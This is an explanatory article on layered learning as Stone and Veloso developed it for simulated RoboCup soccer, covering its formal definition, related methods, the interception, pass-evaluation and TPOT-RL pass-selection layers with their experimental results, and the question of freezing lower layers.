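# Layered learning: building complex autonomous behaviour in stages, and how far each stage can be trusted

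## What is layered learning, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Layered learning is a method of machine learning for tasks that are too hard to learn in one piece. A designer divides the task into a stack of smaller learning tasks, trains a program on the lowest one first, and uses the result in training the next one up. Each smaller task is a *layer*, with its own inputs, outputs, training data and learning algorithm, and the division into layers is the *task decomposition*. The alternative is *monolithic learning*, in which one learner takes on the whole task, from raw inputs to final actions. Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso developed layered learning at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1990s, while building a team of software players for simulated robot soccer.

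### Soccer as a learning problem

RoboCup is an annual robotics competition. A group of university professors, including Veloso, founded it in 1996. Its official goal is a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human World Cup winners by the middle of this century. Some of its leagues use real robots, but the simulation leagues need only computers. In the 2D league, the oldest simulation league, two teams of eleven separate programs play on a flat virtual pitch where circles represent the players and the ball. A central program, the soccer server, keeps the true state of the game. In the 3D league, whose server first came out at the end of 2003, the programs control simulated humanoid robots. Stone and Veloso did their original work in the 2D game.

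A program playing that game (an *agent*) has little information. *A Layered Approach to Learning Client Behaviors in the RoboCup Soccer Server* (Stone and Veloso, 1998) prints a short trace of the messages that pass between the server and one player. Twice a second, the server sends a list of the objects in view, each with a distance and an angle, such as 20.1 and 34 for the goal and 11 and 0 for the ball. The program replies with commands to turn, dash or kick, or with a short message to the other players. The player sees only 45 degrees to either side, so an opponent drops out of view after the player's first dash. Although the player runs straight at a stationary ball, the ball drifts off centre because the simulator adds noise to both sensing and movement. When other players are far enough away, the player may be unable to read their numbers or even tell which team they are on. The trace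 covers about two and a half seconds, from first sight of the ball to a goal.

To play well, the program needs a good *policy*, a rule that maps what an agent perceives to what it does. People can write a policy by hand, or an algorithm can learn one. Three kinds of learning algorithm matter here. In supervised learning, the algorithm is given examples with the right answers and fits a function, such as a neural network or a decision tree, that should also give right answers in new cases. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions without being told which are right, receives a numerical reward, perhaps much later, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidate policies, scores each one by letting it play, drops the poor ones, and makes new candidates by altering and recombining the good ones. When the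 candidates are themselves computer programs, this is called genetic programming.

None of the three coped with soccer as a whole. Supervised learning needs someone to say which command was right at each moment of a match, and nobody knows which was. Reinforcement learning suffers from the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that the number of distinct situations grows exponentially with the number of things to keep track of. A goal is also a very late and ambiguous reward for any single turn or dash. *Layered Learning* (Stone and Veloso, 2000) cites two groups' results as evidence that genetic programming fell short too. Sean Luke and colleagues set out to evolve a complete team for RoboCup-97, then scaled back the plan and wrote the low-level skills by hand. Their team won two of its four games and went out in the second round. The following year, David Andre and Astro Teller let their agents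 learn directly from raw perceptions, and their team did not get past the first round.

Two tournament entries are thin evidence for a general claim, since they only show what two teams managed with the computers of the day. Stone and Veloso seem to have become more careful about the claim. In 1998 they called it "futile" to learn intelligent behaviour straight from what the server provides. By 2000 they described the direct mapping as "intractable given existing learning algorithms", a judgement that better algorithms could overturn.

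### Why smaller tasks might help

A more general argument for decomposition predates robot soccer. *Many-Layered Learning* (Utgoff and Stracuzzi, 2002) illustrates it with a chess ending in which one side has a king and a pawn and the other has only a king. Whether the pawn's side can win depends in part on whether the pawn can outrun the enemy king to the far edge of the board. A learner given only the positions of the pieces has to rediscover this idea separately in every context where it matters, whereas one that has first learned to answer the yes-or-no question "can the pawn outrun the king?" can use the answer as another input. Shapiro took this approach in 1987 and called it structured induction. Utgoff and Stracuzzi report that learning the two concepts in turn took far less time than learning to recognise a win without the decomposition.

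They borrow an explanation from Clark and Thornton. Some regularities show up, however faintly, in the variables a learner receives, and ordinary statistical methods can find them. Others appear only after someone has computed new variables from the old ones, and a blind search for these has nothing to guide it. But a learner may acquire useful new variables as a by-product of simpler tasks it can already manage. On this reading, Stone and Veloso made soccer learnable by teaching the simpler tasks first. The argument depends on someone choosing simpler tasks that yield useful variables, and it does not guarantee that every hard problem has such tasks.

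### Four principles and a definition

Stone and Veloso reduced the method to four principles, which run in substance as follows.

1. No available algorithm can tractably learn the mapping from inputs to outputs directly.
2. People supply a hierarchical task decomposition, built from the bottom up.
3. Learning takes place separately at each layer, and uses data to train the system, to adapt it, or both.
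4. The output of learning in one layer feeds into the next layer.

The first principle covers when to use the method. The third reflects two different reasons for using learning. Some functions are merely awkward to tune by hand, so the designer can train the layer in advance and then *freeze* it, which fixes its learned values. Other functions must cope with circumstances that nobody knows beforehand, such as a particular opponent's habits, so their layers have to keep learning while the agent acts.

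Stone and Veloso call the fourth principle the "key defining characteristic" of the method, and it excludes many systems with more than one learned component. If an engineer trains a speech recogniser and a gripper controller separately and installs both in one robot, this is not layered learning, because neither component had any part in training the other.

The formal version begins with the whole task: given a set of state features *S* and a set of outputs *O*, find the function from *S* to *O* that is most likely to be right about unseen examples. Layered learning replaces this with a series of layers L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ, each of which is a bundle of five things:

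Lᵢ = (Fᵢ, Oᵢ, Tᵢ, Mᵢ, hᵢ)

Stone and Veloso suggested language understanding as a second field for layered learning, though they only sketched the idea. The bottom layer would handle the senses of words, the next the grammar of the sentence, and the top its meaning. In "The carpenter dropped the saw", for example, the bottom layer would have to determine whether "saw" is a tool or the past tense of "see".

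| Symbol | What it stands for | Bottom layer of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fᵢ | the input features that matter for this layer | the words on either side of "saw" |
| Oᵢ | the outputs among which the layer chooses | "tool" or "past tense of *see*" |
| Tᵢ | the training examples, each pairing an input with an output | sentences in which a person has marked the sense |
| Mᵢ | the learning algorithm | a decision-tree learner |
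| hᵢ | the function from Fᵢ to Oᵢ that Mᵢ produces from Tᵢ | a rule such as "after *the*, choose the tool" |

Two conditions tie the stack to the original task. The bottom layer takes all its features from *S*, the raw description of the situation, and the top layer's outputs are those of the whole task, so Oₙ = O. A layer *i* in between can take its features from both *S* and the outputs of any layer beneath it, however far down, so they are drawn from S ∪ O₁ ∪ … ∪ Oᵢ₋₁. Since each layer has its own M, a neural network can sit beneath a decision tree, and a reinforcement learner above both.

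### How one layer shapes the next

Formally, the fourth principle requires that hᵢ, the function learned at each layer below the top, directly affect the learning of the next layer in at least one of three ways.

A learned lower layer may help build the training examples for the next one. In the language case, the designer could run the finished word-sense function over a large body of unmarked text and train the grammar layer on the result. A robot physically carries out its lower skill while the program gathers examples for the next layer, so those examples reflect the robot's exact level of skill at the time. If the lower skill later improves, the examples no longer match what the robot can do.

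The learned function may also supply input features. The grammar layer then receives "tool" as one of its inputs, just as Shapiro's chess learner received the answer to the question about outrunning. This helps most when a few such answers can replace many raw measurements.

The lower layer may instead prune the upper layer's possible outputs. Once the lower layer has identified "saw" as the tool, the grammar layer can skip any analysis that treats the word as a verb. This makes the search smaller, but the upper layer can't recover an answer that was wrongly pruned, whereas it can learn to discount an unreliable feature when its other inputs contradict it.

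The wording of these three influences has varied a little. *Layered Learning and Flexible Teamwork in RoboCup Simulation Agents*, Stone and Veloso's paper for the RoboCup-99 workshop, describes pruning the set of training examples, while the 2000 version describes constructing it. The formal definition is the same in both. *Early Anomaly Detection in Time Series (2020)*, a paper from outside robotics on predicting critical health episodes, keeps the core requirement that each layer affect the learning of the next, and gives training examples and features as the typical routes. Stone and Veloso's soccer program used all three influences across its three layers: intercepting the ball, judging whether a pass would succeed, and choosing where to pass.

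### Neighbouring methods

A layer in Stone and Veloso's sense has a task that a person has named and can test separately, and it may contain an entire neural network or none. A layer of a neural network is different. It is a row of simple computing units, and nobody has to specify what a middle row should compute, because the usual training procedure adjusts all the rows together to reduce one error, measured at the final output.

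The two senses overlap at one point. Utgoff and Stracuzzi argued that a learner restricted to a few rows of computation repeats work because it cannot reuse intermediate results. One of their examples is a logical function that takes seven gates when arranged three deep and nine when arranged two deep. For larger functions, the number of extra gates can grow exponentially. They saw no way to get the necessary depth by ordinary training, and wrote that gradient descent, which reduces error step by step through small changes to a network's values, "works only for shallow networks". That was a fair summary in 2002, but practitioners now train networks with hundreds of rows this way. Such networks form intermediate features of their own, so one argument for having a person lay out the intermediate steps is now much weaker.

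Boosting and stacking also combine several learners, but they apply them all to a single task. Boosting trains a series of simple classifiers, each concentrating on the examples its predecessors got wrong, and combines their votes. Stacking trains a further learner to merge the outputs of several others. It resembles layered learning in that one learner's output becomes another's input. Stone and Veloso distinguish their method by the fact that each layer deals with a different task. A designer could use boosting or stacking within any one layer, but not across layers.

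Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a much closer relative. Most of its early forms used gated behaviours, in which a gating function decides which of several policies, each able to produce low-level actions, controls the agent at the moment. *Automated Imbalanced Classification via Layered Learning (2022)* names the options framework of Sutton and colleagues as a counterpart to layered learning. An option combines a policy with rules for when it may start and when it stops, so that a higher-level learner can select it as if it were one action. Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ algorithm divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks and learns at all levels simultaneously.

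Stone and Veloso drew two contrasts with this family. First, every level in it solves a control task with similar inputs and actions, while a layer in layered learning may produce an estimate or a classification that does not itself control an action. Second, none of the hierarchical methods they surveyed had yet run in a large, complex domain. The second contrast depended on when they were writing. The first holds for their soccer program but does not follow from the definition of layered learning. In 1993, Long-Ji Lin had a robot learn its behaviours, fixed them, and then trained a gating function to choose among them. The fixed behaviours determined what the gate could choose, which looks very much like one layer shaping the outputs of the next. The two approaches therefore seem to overlap, with layered learning broader in the kinds of learner it admits and stricter in requiring each layer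 to influence the training of the one above.

### Brooks's robots and what they lacked

The idea of adding new abilities on top of working ones predates layered learning. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed building a robot's control system in "levels of competence". At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it also wanders about, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. Further levels, up to level 7, were to cover map-making, planning and reasoning about how objects behave. The usual practice was to build the software as a chain from sensing through planning to movement, and the robot could do nothing until every link existed. When Brooks wrote the paper, he had finished levels 0 and 1 and begun level 2.

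The engineer builds level 0 as a complete control system, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it. Level 1 then runs alongside it. Its modules can read level 0's internal data and *suppress* a level 0 signal, replacing it with their own for a set time. If level 1 sends nothing further in that time, level 0's own signal takes effect again. In Brooks's robot, one level 1 module chose a new heading every ten seconds or so. Another combined that heading with the repulsive force that level 0 had computed from the sonar readings, and the result replaced level 0's command to move away. Brooks named this scheme the subsumption architecture. His physical robot spent some hours roaming a laboratory and a machine room without a collision, though he conceded that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly".

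The scheme did not include learning. Brooks wrote the modules by hand, as small state machines that called short Lisp programs, and remarked only that the robot's tendency to overshoot might serve as a basis for adapting some parameters. Ten years later, Prescott and Redgrave (1996) reported in *Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems* that researchers had tried some forms of learning on Brooks's robots, but that the subject was "still at an early stage". Maja Mataric had meanwhile used the architecture to build group behaviours, such as flocking, on top of simpler ones. Stone and Veloso discussed her work in 1998 and described themselves as more committed to using machine learning wherever possible, because they wanted to study how learned behaviours at different levels interact.

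Like Brooks's design, layered learning builds higher functions on lower ones, but it lacks the robustness that Brooks claimed for his robots. Each of his levels, together with those beneath it, could run the robot, so if a higher level failed, the robot still worked, with simpler behaviour. Stone dropped that requirement to reach high-level behaviour sooner. A layer that only estimates whether a pass will succeed cannot play soccer, and a layer that chooses passes from those estimates has no sensible fallback if they are wrong, unless the designer provides one.

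### What people must still supply

Stone and Veloso acknowledge two limits of layered learning. People must choose how to decompose the task and which learning algorithm to use for each layer. They call it a "paradigm" or "method" rather than an "algorithm" because the formalism doesn't produce the layers, so someone must define L₁ to Lₙ before it can be applied. Utgoff and Stracuzzi made the same point when they observed that the system relies on a teacher to decide what to teach, and when.

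Stone and Veloso saw a partial remedy for the first limit. If another algorithm could propose decompositions but could not rank them, a designer could train a layered system on each proposal and use its performance as the score. That would require a full round of training for every candidate, and it leaves open where the candidates come from. Nested Q-learning, the only system they cite that generated its own hierarchy, had by then handled only problems with about a hundred states. More recently, *Automated Imbalanced Classification via Layered Learning* has derived the layers automatically, by clustering the data, for problems in which a program must sort cases into two classes, one of them rare. This is progress on the first limit, but sorting cases into two classes is still far from decomposing a team game.

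The second limit is also one of the method's attractions, because it leaves designers free to match the algorithm to the subtask. Stone and Veloso used a neural network where they needed a continuous output, a decision tree where many of the inputs were probably irrelevant, and a reinforcement learner of their own design where training data were scarce. They based each choice on their knowledge of the algorithms and of soccer, so when such a system plays well, it does so partly because of its designers' judgement.

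Dividing a system into layers also lets people test each layer separately. Stone and Veloso validated each of their learned layers in controlled experiments, which suggests that people might come to trust such a system one layer at a time.

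## How did Stone and Veloso build a soccer player from three learned layers?

Stone and Veloso used their three learned layers (interception, pass evaluation and pass selection) for only one recurring moment of a match, when a player runs to meet a moving ball, gets it, and has to decide what to do with it. They wrote the rest of the player's behaviour by hand, including where it stands while another player has the ball.

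### What a player cannot know

A player must deal with noise and a narrow field of view. The server also sends observations and accepts commands on separate clocks, so the player cannot simply look, act once and look again. It must keep acting because the game continues whether or not it does.

Players can talk, but all 22 share a single low-capacity channel. Stone tested it by having one player ask its ten teammates where they were. The player heard one reply when all ten answered at once, and an average of eight when they staggered their answers over about two and a half seconds. Opponents also hear the messages and can repeat old ones to cause confusion, so Stone's players stamped each message with the time in a code fixed before the match. In a five-minute test against a team that broadcast 73 false messages, every player who heard one ignored it.

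The last difficulty is what Stone and Veloso call *opaque transitions*. A player that kicks the ball away often can't see where it ends up, who reaches it, or what that player does next, so it doesn't know what situation its action led to. This hardly matters for intercepting a ball, where the result is clear within seconds, but it rules out most standard ways of learning where to pass. The size of the problem does too, since Stone put the number of distinct states of the simulated game at more than 10¹⁹⁸.

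### Layer 1: intercepting the ball

If a player runs straight at a ball rolling roughly towards it, the ball may slip past because noise in its movement carries it off line. If the player instead turns towards where the ball is going to be, it may lose sight of the ball and then cannot correct its own course.

The first layer's inputs are the ball's distance, its angle, and its distance 250 milliseconds earlier. The earlier distance stands in for the ball's speed, which Stone and Veloso's version of the server did not provide. The layer's only output is the angle to turn before dashing forward.

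They trained this skill on a defender placed just in front of its own goal. A shooter some distance away repeatedly kicked the ball at full power straight at the defender. Because of the noise, a defender that stood still stopped only 35% of the shots, and one that kept running directly at the ball stopped 53%.

To collect training examples, the defender watched the ball until it came close, turned by a random angle of up to 45 degrees to either side of it, and dashed. A supervising program with a view of the whole pitch recorded each attempt as a save, a goal or a miss (a shot that went wide), then put everyone back in place. The defender failed 76% of the time, but only the saves were used for training. Each save paired a situation with a turn that had worked, so nobody had to write down the right answers that supervised learning needs.

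The learner was a very small neural network with three inputs, four hidden units and one output. Stone and Veloso trained it on different numbers of examples and tested each version on 1,000 new shots from the same set-up.

| Training examples | Goals (%) | Saves (%) | Saves as a share of shots on goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 57 | 63 |
| 200 | 18 | 73 | 80 |
| 300 | 13 | 81 | 86 |
| 400 | 13 | 81 | 86 |
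| 500 | 10 | 84 | 89 |
| 750 | 9 | 86 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 83 | 89 |
| 4,773 | 9 | 84 | 90 |

The last column leaves out shots that went wide, which the defender had little chance of reaching. Performance levels off at about 750 examples, when the defender stops 91% of shots on goal, and six times as many examples bring no further gain.

Learning may not have been necessary here. Michael Bowling, another student on the project, wrote the best analytic interception he could. It used the ball's last two positions to project where the ball would be half a second later, and sent the defender there. It stopped 86% of shots on goal, which Stone and Veloso describe as comparable to the network's 91%. Stone then examined the network's weights and found that its output depended mainly on the ball's angle. He replaced the network with a short table giving one turn for each angle between −7 and 7 degrees,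 and the table also stopped 91% of shots.

The first layer did learn a skill, but one that fits in a small table. Stone and Veloso say they chose learning because collecting data was easier than tuning the behaviour by hand. In Stone's fuller account, however, the two approaches took about equal effort, and he preferred the learned version because he wanted to study learning.

He also varied the noise in the ball's motion and the shooter's aim. With no noise, the network and the simple policy of running straight at the ball both stopped every shot. When the shooter aimed four degrees wide of the goal's centre, still with no noise, the network stopped 99% of shots and the simple policy 10%. Doubling the normal noise cut the network's success rate from 91% to 73% and the simple policy's from 60% to 47%. The network kept its lead, but the 91% figure clearly applies to the noise level at which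 it trained.

### Layer 2: judging a pass

To receive a pass, a player must intercept the ball, which the defender has already learned to do. The second layer therefore reuses the interception network, now frozen, and learns to predict whether a pass to a particular teammate will succeed.

Stone and Veloso again used an artificial practice set-up, placing the passer behind the ball and scattering three teammates and four opponents at random over a region in front of it. The passer announced that it was about to pass, and the teammates replied with what they could see. During training, the passer picked one of them at random, recorded the situation, and kicked. The receiver and all four opponents went for the ball using the interception network. The trial was a success if the receiver got the ball and moved it forward, a failure if an opponent cleared it, and a miss if nobody reached it.

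In this way the first layer shaped the training data of the second.

For each trial the passer recorded 174 features, half from its own viewpoint and half from the receiver's. Some were distances and angles to other players, and others were counts, such as the number of opponents within a certain angle of the line to the receiver. Stone and Veloso did not try to choose the features carefully. They expected many to be useless and picked a learning algorithm that could ignore those.

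Stone and Veloso used C4.5, Ross Quinlan's program for building decision trees, with its default settings. A decision tree is a series of questions about the features, in which each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. C4.5 chooses the questions by how well they separate the training examples. It can also handle missing values, which matters when some players are out of sight or a teammate's message doesn't arrive.

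From 5,000 training passes, C4.5 built a decision tree with 87 nodes. The tree predicts failure if any opponent is within 6 degrees of the receiver, as seen by the passer. Otherwise, it predicts success if the opponent nearest the passing line is more than 13 degrees away. These two tests classify nearly half the training examples, and the remaining branches handle passes with an opponent closer to the line. The tree was wrong on 26% of its own training examples, so it failed to capture much of what determines whether a pass succeeds.

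C4.5 gives each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1. Stone and Veloso combined the prediction and its score into a single number, which is positive for a predicted success, negative for a predicted failure and zero for a predicted miss. A player with three possible receivers can then pass to the one with the highest number.

Stone and Veloso tested the tree on 5,000 new trials in the same set-up. Passes to a random teammate had succeeded 51% of the time, and this rose to 65% when the tree chose the receiver. They also give the results separately for different levels of confidence that a pass would succeed.

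| Confidence score | Trials | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Miss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .8–.9 | 1,050 | 79 | 15 | 5 |
| .7–.8 | 3,485 | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| .6–.7 | 185 | 58 | 31 | 10 |
| All trials | 5,000 | 65 | 26 | 8 |

The total also includes trials in which the tree expected every available pass to fail and the passer had to kick anyway.

The scores rank the passes correctly, at least at the top. Over thousands of trials, passes in the highest band succeeded 16 percentage points more often than those in the middle band. The five-point gap between the middle and lowest bands is less certain, because with 185 trials it could easily be chance.

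The scores are too optimistic if read as probabilities. If a score of .75 meant a 75% chance of success, between 70% and 80% of the passes in the middle band should have succeeded. Only 63% did, and with 3,485 trials that shortfall is not due to chance. The success rates in the other two bands are also just below the bands' lower limits. One likely reason is that the passer picks the highest of three scores, and the highest of several imperfect estimates tends to be too high. The tree's training passes went to teammates picked at random, so they had no such bias. A designer who wanted to know how often a pass would succeed would have to measure it, as Stone and Veloso did, rather than rely on the score.

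Seven in ten trials also fell into the middle band, so for most passes the score did little to separate good situations from bad.

Stone ran two further comparisons. With no opponents on the pitch, 86% of passes arrived, which is the most any judge of passes could achieve with receivers of this skill. The 79% in the highest band is not far below that. A passer that always chose the closest teammate, without any learning, succeeded 64% of the time, so the tree's 65% when the player has to pass is practically no better.

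Stone answered that a player in a real match doesn't have to pass. It can dribble or shoot instead, and the closest-teammate rule doesn't indicate when it should. This is a fair defence of the tree, but comparing 79% with 64% overstates the tree's advantage. The 79% comes from the one-fifth of trials in which the tree's confidence was highest, and many of those were probably easy passes that the simple rule would have completed too. A stricter test would have compared the two on the same trials.

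### Does the judgement survive in a full game?

In 1997 Stone and Veloso acknowledged that they had trained and tested the combined skills in "a limited, artificial situation", with the passer in a fixed position and the other players placed within a restricted area. They said it was unclear whether the tree would work in the wider range of situations in a game.

Stone and Veloso tested the decision tree in a complete player. The player turned until it saw the ball, chased the ball when it estimated that it was the nearest on its team, and otherwise kept to its position. When it had the ball, it listed the teammates it could sensibly pass to and chose the one the tree scored highest. If the tree predicted that every pass would fail, the player dribbled or kicked the ball forward.

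For comparison, Stone built teams that differed only in how they picked from the list. One picked at random, and another followed a fixed order of preference that favoured the right wing, which the group had written by hand for an earlier competition. Their opponents also passed at random and crowded all their outfield positions onto one side of the pitch, so that some of the passer's teammates were clearly more open than others. Each pairing played 34 five-minute games, and those not counted in the table as wins or losses were draws.

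| How the team chose a receiver | Opponents crowded on | Games won–lost | Goals for–against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | their right | 19–9 | 135–97 |
| At random | their right | 14–12 | 115–111 |
| Right wing preferred | their right | 11–14 | 104–105 |
| Right wing preferred | their left | 8–16 | 114–128 |
| Decision tree, ignoring nearby opponents | their right | 13–16 | 91–108 |

The tree did best, and it beat the hand-written rule even where the opponents' formation favoured that rule. The evidence is moderate, because if two teams were equal, a given team would still do at least as well as 19 to 9 about 4% of the time, though the goal difference also favours the tree. The opponents' formation also rewarded passing to a teammate with nobody near the passing line, which is what the tree had learned to detect. But the tree still worked in eleven-against-eleven games after training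 on a fixed passer and seven randomly scattered players.

The last row of the table shows how much the results depended on a check that Stone wrote by hand. Players could not kick the ball through their own bodies, so a player standing between the ball and its target had to walk round the ball first, and a nearby opponent could take it in the meantime. With the check, a player with an opponent close by considered only passes it could make at once, and if there were none it kicked the ball away instead of dribbling. Without the check, the team with the tree lost more games than it won, and did worse than the team that passed at random with the check in place.

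The tree estimates whether a pass will arrive once the player has kicked it, but it has no information about whether the player will have time to kick. The designers had to notice this gap, and they filled it outside the learned layer.

### Layer 3: choosing where to pass

A pass that is likely to arrive may still be a bad choice. In Stone's example, the tree predicts that all three of a player's forward passes will fail and that two backward passes will succeed. Passing backward is sensible if the teammate who receives the ball usually passes it on well, but if that teammate tends to lose the ball, the player would do better to risk a forward pass. A forward pass is also better if these particular opponents are poor at intercepting, because the tree learned from opponents of a fixed standard and its predictions don't adjust for weaker ones.

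Practice drills can't answer such questions, because the answers depend on the other players in that game. The third layer therefore has to learn during matches, from delayed results. Reinforcement learning is the natural choice, but the standard algorithms did not suit the task.

Q-learning, the best-known reinforcement learning method, keeps an estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. After acting, the agent adjusts that estimate towards the value of the situation it has reached. A soccer player often cannot see that new situation. It also gets the ball only about once a minute, far too rarely to explore a game with 10¹⁹⁸ states. Its teammates are learning too, so the value of passing to them keeps changing.

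Stone and Veloso devised their own algorithm for these conditions and called it TPOT-RL, for team-partitioned, opaque-transition reinforcement learning. It works as follows.

1. **Divide the learning among the team.** The formation has eleven positions, and each player learns only what to do from its own. The left defender never needs to know when the right forward should shoot. When the players can communicate freely, between games, they can copy each other's results and so become able to play anywhere.

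2. **Reduce the situation to a few labels.** In Stone's experiments the player with the ball had eight options: to kick towards either goal, any of the four corner flags, or either end of the halfway line. For each option it ran the pass-evaluation tree as if a teammate were standing at the target. A score above .734 counted as "success" and anything lower as "failure". Stone chose that threshold because it divided the predictions into two groups of roughly equal size. The positions of 22 players and a ball thus became eight labels.

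3. **Assume that only an option's own label matters.** Eight two-way labels can combine in 256 ways. With eleven positions and eight possible kicks, a full table would need 256 × 11 × 8 = 22,528 estimates. TPOT-RL takes the value of a kick to depend only on the player's position and on the label for that kick, whatever the labels for the other seven. That leaves 2 × 11 × 8 = 176 estimates for the whole team, or 16 for each player.

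4. **Discard the options labelled "failure".** The player chooses only among kicks that the tree expects to succeed. Usually it takes the one with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries another in case the estimates are wrong. It does this less and less as training goes on.

5. **Wait, and learn from what happens.** The player remembers what it did and watches the game for a limited time. It then gives the kick a reward, *r*, which is highest for an immediate goal and shrinks the longer the good result takes to arrive. Because goals are rare, a designer can also reward progress towards one.

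The adjustment is a single line:

Q(v, a) ← Q(v, a) + α (r − Q(v, a))

Here *v* is the simplified description of the situation, *a* is the kick, Q(v, a) is the current estimate of that kick's value, and α sets how far one result can move the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 20, the kick leads to a reward of 60, and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 20 + 0.1 × (60 − 20), or 24.

In this line, TPOT-RL uses only the reward that eventually arrives. Q-learning would also include the estimated value of the next situation, which the player here may never see. Each TPOT-RL estimate therefore doesn't depend on the others, and if a teammate improves, a few more tries are enough to correct it. But the reward is also affected by everything the other 21 players do in the meantime, so any one result is weak evidence about the kick, and the player has to average over many.

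The designers compressed the problem heavily because each player had few decisions to learn from. They trained the players over series of ten-minute games, and the published graph of one series covers about 160 games. At one possession a minute, each player would make around 1,600 decisions, or roughly 100 for each of its 16 estimates. If the table had been many times larger, most entries would have had almost no data.

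The compression depends entirely on the second layer, which supplies nearly all the third layer's inputs and also determines which actions it can consider. Stone acknowledges that such a filter can remove the best available action. In his example, the player should pass forward against opponents who intercept badly, even though the tree predicts failure. The filter stops the player from considering that pass, so it can never learn that the tree underestimates the chance of success against these opponents. The third layer was meant to adapt to the opposition, but it can choose only among the actions allowed by a second layer that Stone and Veloso had already fixed.

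Stone and Veloso tested the learned policy by playing two otherwise identical teams against each other. Both began by passing at random, but one adjusted its choices with TPOT-RL while the other kept passing at random. Over the series, the learning team outscored its opponent by a wide margin. Since nothing else differed, the advantage must have come from the choice of passes. A team that passes at random is a low standard, however, and for their paper on TPOT-RL they also tested against goal-directed opponents. They never trained against an opponent that was also learning, because two teams that keep adapting to each other may never settle on a strategy.

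Stone planned two more layers but had built neither when he finished the work. In *strategic positioning*, the team would use its learned passing while learning which formation suits it best, since he had picked the formation for the passing experiments arbitrarily. In *strategic adaptation*, it would train separate policies against a range of opponents. At the start of a new match, it would gather statistics for perhaps a minute, find the most similar past opponent, and use the policy it had learned against that team. This would have addressed the third layer's greatest practical weakness, its need for many games against the same team.

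### Winning tournaments

The team, CMUnited, entered the first three RoboCup simulation tournaments. In 1997 it reached the semi-finals in a field of 29 teams. In 1998 it won in a field of 34, with a total score across the tournament that Stone and Veloso give as 66–0. Their next entry won in 1999 with a total score of 110–0. They give the size of that field as 37 teams in one paper and 38 in another. *Peter Stone's Selected Publications* lists a book based on his doctoral thesis about the work, and the book's description includes the 110–0 score.

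Stone and Veloso offer the tournaments as "supporting evidence, rather than proof", because a competition is not a controlled test and cannot separate the good parts of a system from the bad. The scores alone therefore don't show that layered learning beat everyone else's methods. How much their separate tests of each layer prove about the whole team is a different question. Stone and Veloso also name two other causes of their success.

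One factor is the quality of the low-level skills, which Patrick Riley programmed. The other is how the players organised themselves. Before a match they shared what Stone and Veloso called a *locker-room agreement*, a set of conventions that let them act together with very little communication. It defined positions as regions within which a player could move, formations that the whole team could switch between, and set plays for situations such as kick-offs and corners. In 1997 the team normally played four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards. It switched to eight defenders if it was ahead near the end, and to four forwards if it was behind. Every player could track the time and the score, so they could all switch at once without sending a message.

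The team's flexible positions and set plays were not learned, and they had a large effect. Stone and Veloso played a team with both features against an otherwise identical team with rigid positions and no set plays. The flexible team won 34 of 38 games, drew three and scored 223 goals to 82. Either feature alone was enough to win most games. In a separate full-game test, a team using the learned pass evaluation scored 135 goals to 97. The two tests used different opponents and game lengths, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that the learned layers contributed most to the team's success.

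Stone and Veloso did not keep all three learned layers in their players as they had trained them. They had developed the interception network for an early version of the soccer server. A later version gave players the ball's speed, which made a direct calculation easier, and Stone and Veloso switched to a hand-written interception skill. The network's lasting contribution was to the pass-evaluation tree, which they trained on examples from players that used the network.

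In a ten-minute tournament match, each player makes only about ten decisions with the ball. That is far too few to learn a pass-selection policy for an unfamiliar opponent, so any benefit from the third layer had to come from earlier training against other teams.

The tree's confidence scores, meanwhile, described passes among players who used the old network, and may not have fitted players with the hand-written skill.

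## Should a lower layer be frozen before the next one learns?

Freezing a lower layer prevents a mismatch between it and the next layer during training. Stone and Veloso had a similar mismatch after training, between their pass-evaluation tree and their hand-written interception skill. But freezing also stops the designer from changing the lower skill, even if using it in the whole task shows that it should have been different.

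A small calculation illustrates both sides. Suppose two layers have 1,000 candidate policies each. In *sequential layered learning*, the original form of the method, the program finds the best lower policy, freezes it, and then finds the best upper policy to go with it. That takes 2,000 comparisons, whereas there are a million possible pairs. Let J(h₁, h₂) be how well two policies perform the whole task together, and let h₁* be the lower policy that does best in its own practice exercise. Then

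max over h₂ of J(h₁*, h₂) ≤ max over h₁ and h₂ of J(h₁, h₂)

The frozen stack can at most equal the best pair, and does so only if h₁* belongs to a best pair. But the inequality compares the best policies that exist, which a learner may not find. With time for 5,000 trials, a learner could easily finish the sequential search but could try only half a percent of the pairs.

Whiteson and Stone (2003), in *Concurrent Layered Learning*, proposed a compromise in which the lower layer first learns in its own exercise, then keeps learning while the layer above it trains. Whiteson, Kohl and colleagues (2005), in *Evolving Soccer Keepaway Players through Task Decomposition*, explain the difference in terms of constraints and guidance. Freezing makes the lower layer's result a constraint, which rules out some solutions altogether. Concurrent layered learning uses that result as guidance, which only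 starts the search in a promising place.

### Keepaway and neuroevolution

Both groups tested these methods on keepaway, a small part of soccer in which one side tries to keep the ball from the other. In their version, three keepers start just inside a large circle, with one taker in the middle. The keepers score a point for every completed pass, and the game ends when the taker touches the ball or the ball leaves the circle.

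The simulator, SoccerBots, is simpler than RoboCup's and runs about ten times as fast. It gives the players exact information, but the game is still awkward because the players can't hold the ball, they are large for the size of the pitch, and the ball moves only slightly faster than they do. A keeper has to approach the ball from the right angle and at the right speed to kick it in a chosen direction.

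All three keepers run the same program, whose top level is a short hand-written decision tree. A keeper near the ball passes to the teammate who looks safer. A keeper away from the ball tries to get open for a pass, unless a teammate has announced a pass to it, in which case it goes to intercept. Four small neural networks do the rest, and in the layered versions they learn in this order:

1. *Intercept* reaches a moving ball as quickly as possible.
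2. *Pass* kicks the ball at a given angle.
3. *Pass evaluation* estimates how likely a pass to a given teammate is to succeed.
4. *Get open* moves a keeper to a place where a pass would be useful.

The taker simply runs the learned intercept network.

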